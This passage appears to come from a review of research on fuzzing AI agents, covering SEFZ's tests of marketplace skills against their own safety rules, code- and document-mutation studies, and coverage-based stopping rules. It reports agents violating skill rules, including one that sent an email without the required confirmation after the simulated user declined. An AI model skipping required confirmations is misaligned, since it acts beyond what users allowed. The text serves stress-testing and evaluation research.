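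4. A language model labels the logged events, for example as changing something or handling sensitive data.
5. Ordinary code searches the log for the forbidden pattern.

The final search always gives the same verdict on the same labelled log. A language model can still make mistakes in steps 1 and 4, where it interprets the rule and the events.

SEFZ also uses the pattern to score each run. A run scores one third if it contains the start of the forbidden path, two thirds if it also contains the guarded action, and one if nothing blocks the path between them. This score makes up 70% of the reward. The other 30% is the share of event patterns in the log that no earlier run produced. SEFZ uses the reward to decide which family of operators to try more often and which messages to build on.

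These scores are coarse. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete a document, and the agent asks for confirmation, receives a clear yes and deletes it. The run scores two thirds even though the agent did everything right, and an agent that nearly skipped the question would get the same score. If a quarter of the run's event patterns are new, the reward is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/4, or about 0.54.

### How many skills broke their own rules

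Li and colleagues collected 13,433 skills from the OpenClaw marketplace and selected 402 that had explicit safety rules, could change something and handled sensitive resources. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, SEFZ reported violations in 120 of them (29.9%). The rate ranged from 19.3% to 34.7% across six subject areas. These rates don't apply to the marketplace as a whole, since most skills didn't meet the selection criteria.

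Li and colleagues give no false-positive rate. They say only that overly coarse labels caused trouble in "very few cases", such as when registering a web address and posting a comment got the same label. SEFZ also runs each conversation three times and merges the logs, which could cause false alarms if the merged log contains a forbidden path that no single run followed.

SEFZ also checks every skill against a few general rules, such as requiring confirmation before deletions, even if the skill file doesn't contain them. The paper doesn't report how many of the 120 skills broke only these general rules. It describes violations in 26 deployed skills as previously unknown. Maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed three of these when the paper was written.

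In one of the highlighted cases, a skill for Google Workspace required a "yes" before sending email. The simulated user answered "I'm not going to generate that content", and the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had agreed by supplying the details earlier. Li and colleagues call the answer an explicit refusal, but it reads more as if the language model playing the user had declined to write its next line. The agent was still wrong to send the email without a "yes", though a real user would be unlikely to give that answer.

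The paper attributes most violations to poorly written skills. Some rules use undefined terms such as "critical action", some cover one command but not another that does the same thing, and some warnings come long after the instructions they apply to. These causes are plausible, but a more careful model might have followed some of the rules anyway. Running the same conversations on several models would help distinguish violations caused by bad rules from those caused by a model's bad judgement.

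In an ablation on 50 skills, the full version of SEFZ found violations in 17. The number fell to 12 when the model that writes messages was no longer shown which earlier ones had worked, to 11 when SEFZ chose goals and operators at random, and to 8 when fixed paraphrase templates replaced the model's messages. As with VeriGrey, how the fuzzer writes its inputs seems to matter most. The paper's introduction attributes the first drop to removing the path score, but the experiment removed the examples of earlier messages, so the score's contribution remains unknown.

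*SkillFuzz* (2026) addresses a related problem, searching for combinations of skills that lead an agent towards goals nobody intended.

### Changing the files themselves

Other researchers alter the files that an agent reads but not the request. Code is convenient for this because a tester can rewrite it without changing what it does, then use the project's tests as the oracle.

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied 14 such rewrites at random, including swapping the branches of a condition, renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. The tests covered 54 real software issues, four models and two agent frameworks. Each agent attempted each issue 20 times with the original code and once with each of 20 altered versions. The repeated runs on the original code separate the effect of the changes from the agent's ordinary variation, and most of the fuzzers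 lack this control. The share of successful attempts fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in six of the 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark.

When the altered code contained too many decoys, agents often noticed and restored the original files. Mahmud and colleagues therefore limited the number of decoys, and any tester who alters files may need to do the same.

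In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid information from the agent by routing imports through chains of four intermediate files, placing fake copies near the file that needed fixing, and moving constants into separate files. The average success rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Some of the drop happened because the changes made the task harder, as they would for a human programmer.

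For documents, the largest study is *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026). It tests systems that answer questions from a document collection, not agents that choose among tools. Kim and colleagues produced 28,500 mutants with 11 operators, such as adding typos, irrelevant sentences or statements that contradict the original. A language model judged whether the evidence for the original answer survived each change. The answer should stay the same if it did and change if it didn't. The systems violated this expectation in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases, depending on the dataset and where the change was made. Contradictions caused the most violations in every dataset.

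Kim and colleagues changed the stored documents before the system indexed them in one method, and the retrieved text just before the model read it in the other. Of the failures that either method found, only 12% to 45% were found by both. Altering responses on their way to an agent, as a proxy does, is therefore a poor substitute for altering the stored text, because a stored change can also affect what the system retrieves.

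None of these three studies uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next change. Mahmud and colleagues deliberately avoided such feedback and describe their results as lower bounds on the damage a guided search could do.

### What a finite list of obligations is worth

With U-Fuzz's list of obligations, a tester knows when to stop and what remains untested. The list grows as U-Fuzz keeps new seeds, whereas TAI3's list of parameter classes is fixed. SEFZ has a weaker stopping rule. It ends a search after 50 test conversations, after 15 in a row without a new violation, or once it has covered every guardrail. Fifteen conversations without a new violation could mean that the agent is safe or that the fuzzer is no longer generating useful new tests.

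Because of these additions, U-Fuzz has no natural stopping point beyond the current round, and Meng and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of runs. Covering an obligation is also weak evidence of reliability. If one rewording in twenty makes the assistant miss Dana's airport, a single rewording will probably not reveal the problem, but U-Fuzz will still mark the obligation as covered.

The main weakness is that someone has to think of the operators. U-Fuzz can replace Dana's airport with a newer value, but it has no operator that adds a conflicting record without indicating which one is current. It could reach 100% coverage without trying this, although contradictions were the most damaging change in the study by Kim and colleagues. The experiments on code suggest a similar problem. Both sets of changes preserved what the programs did, but one lowered success by at most 6.7 points and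 the other by 17. The models and issues differed, so the operators may not explain the whole gap, but a tester who used only the first set could easily have concluded that agents cope well with rewritten code.

A better source of operators is the record of what has changed in practice. Liu and colleagues drew their operators from the version histories of real MCP servers, and a tester could do the same with the edit history of a memory store or code repository. Whenever a new kind of change caused a failure in use, the tester could add an operator for it. The operator would add new obligations, so measured coverage would fall until the fuzzer had tried them.
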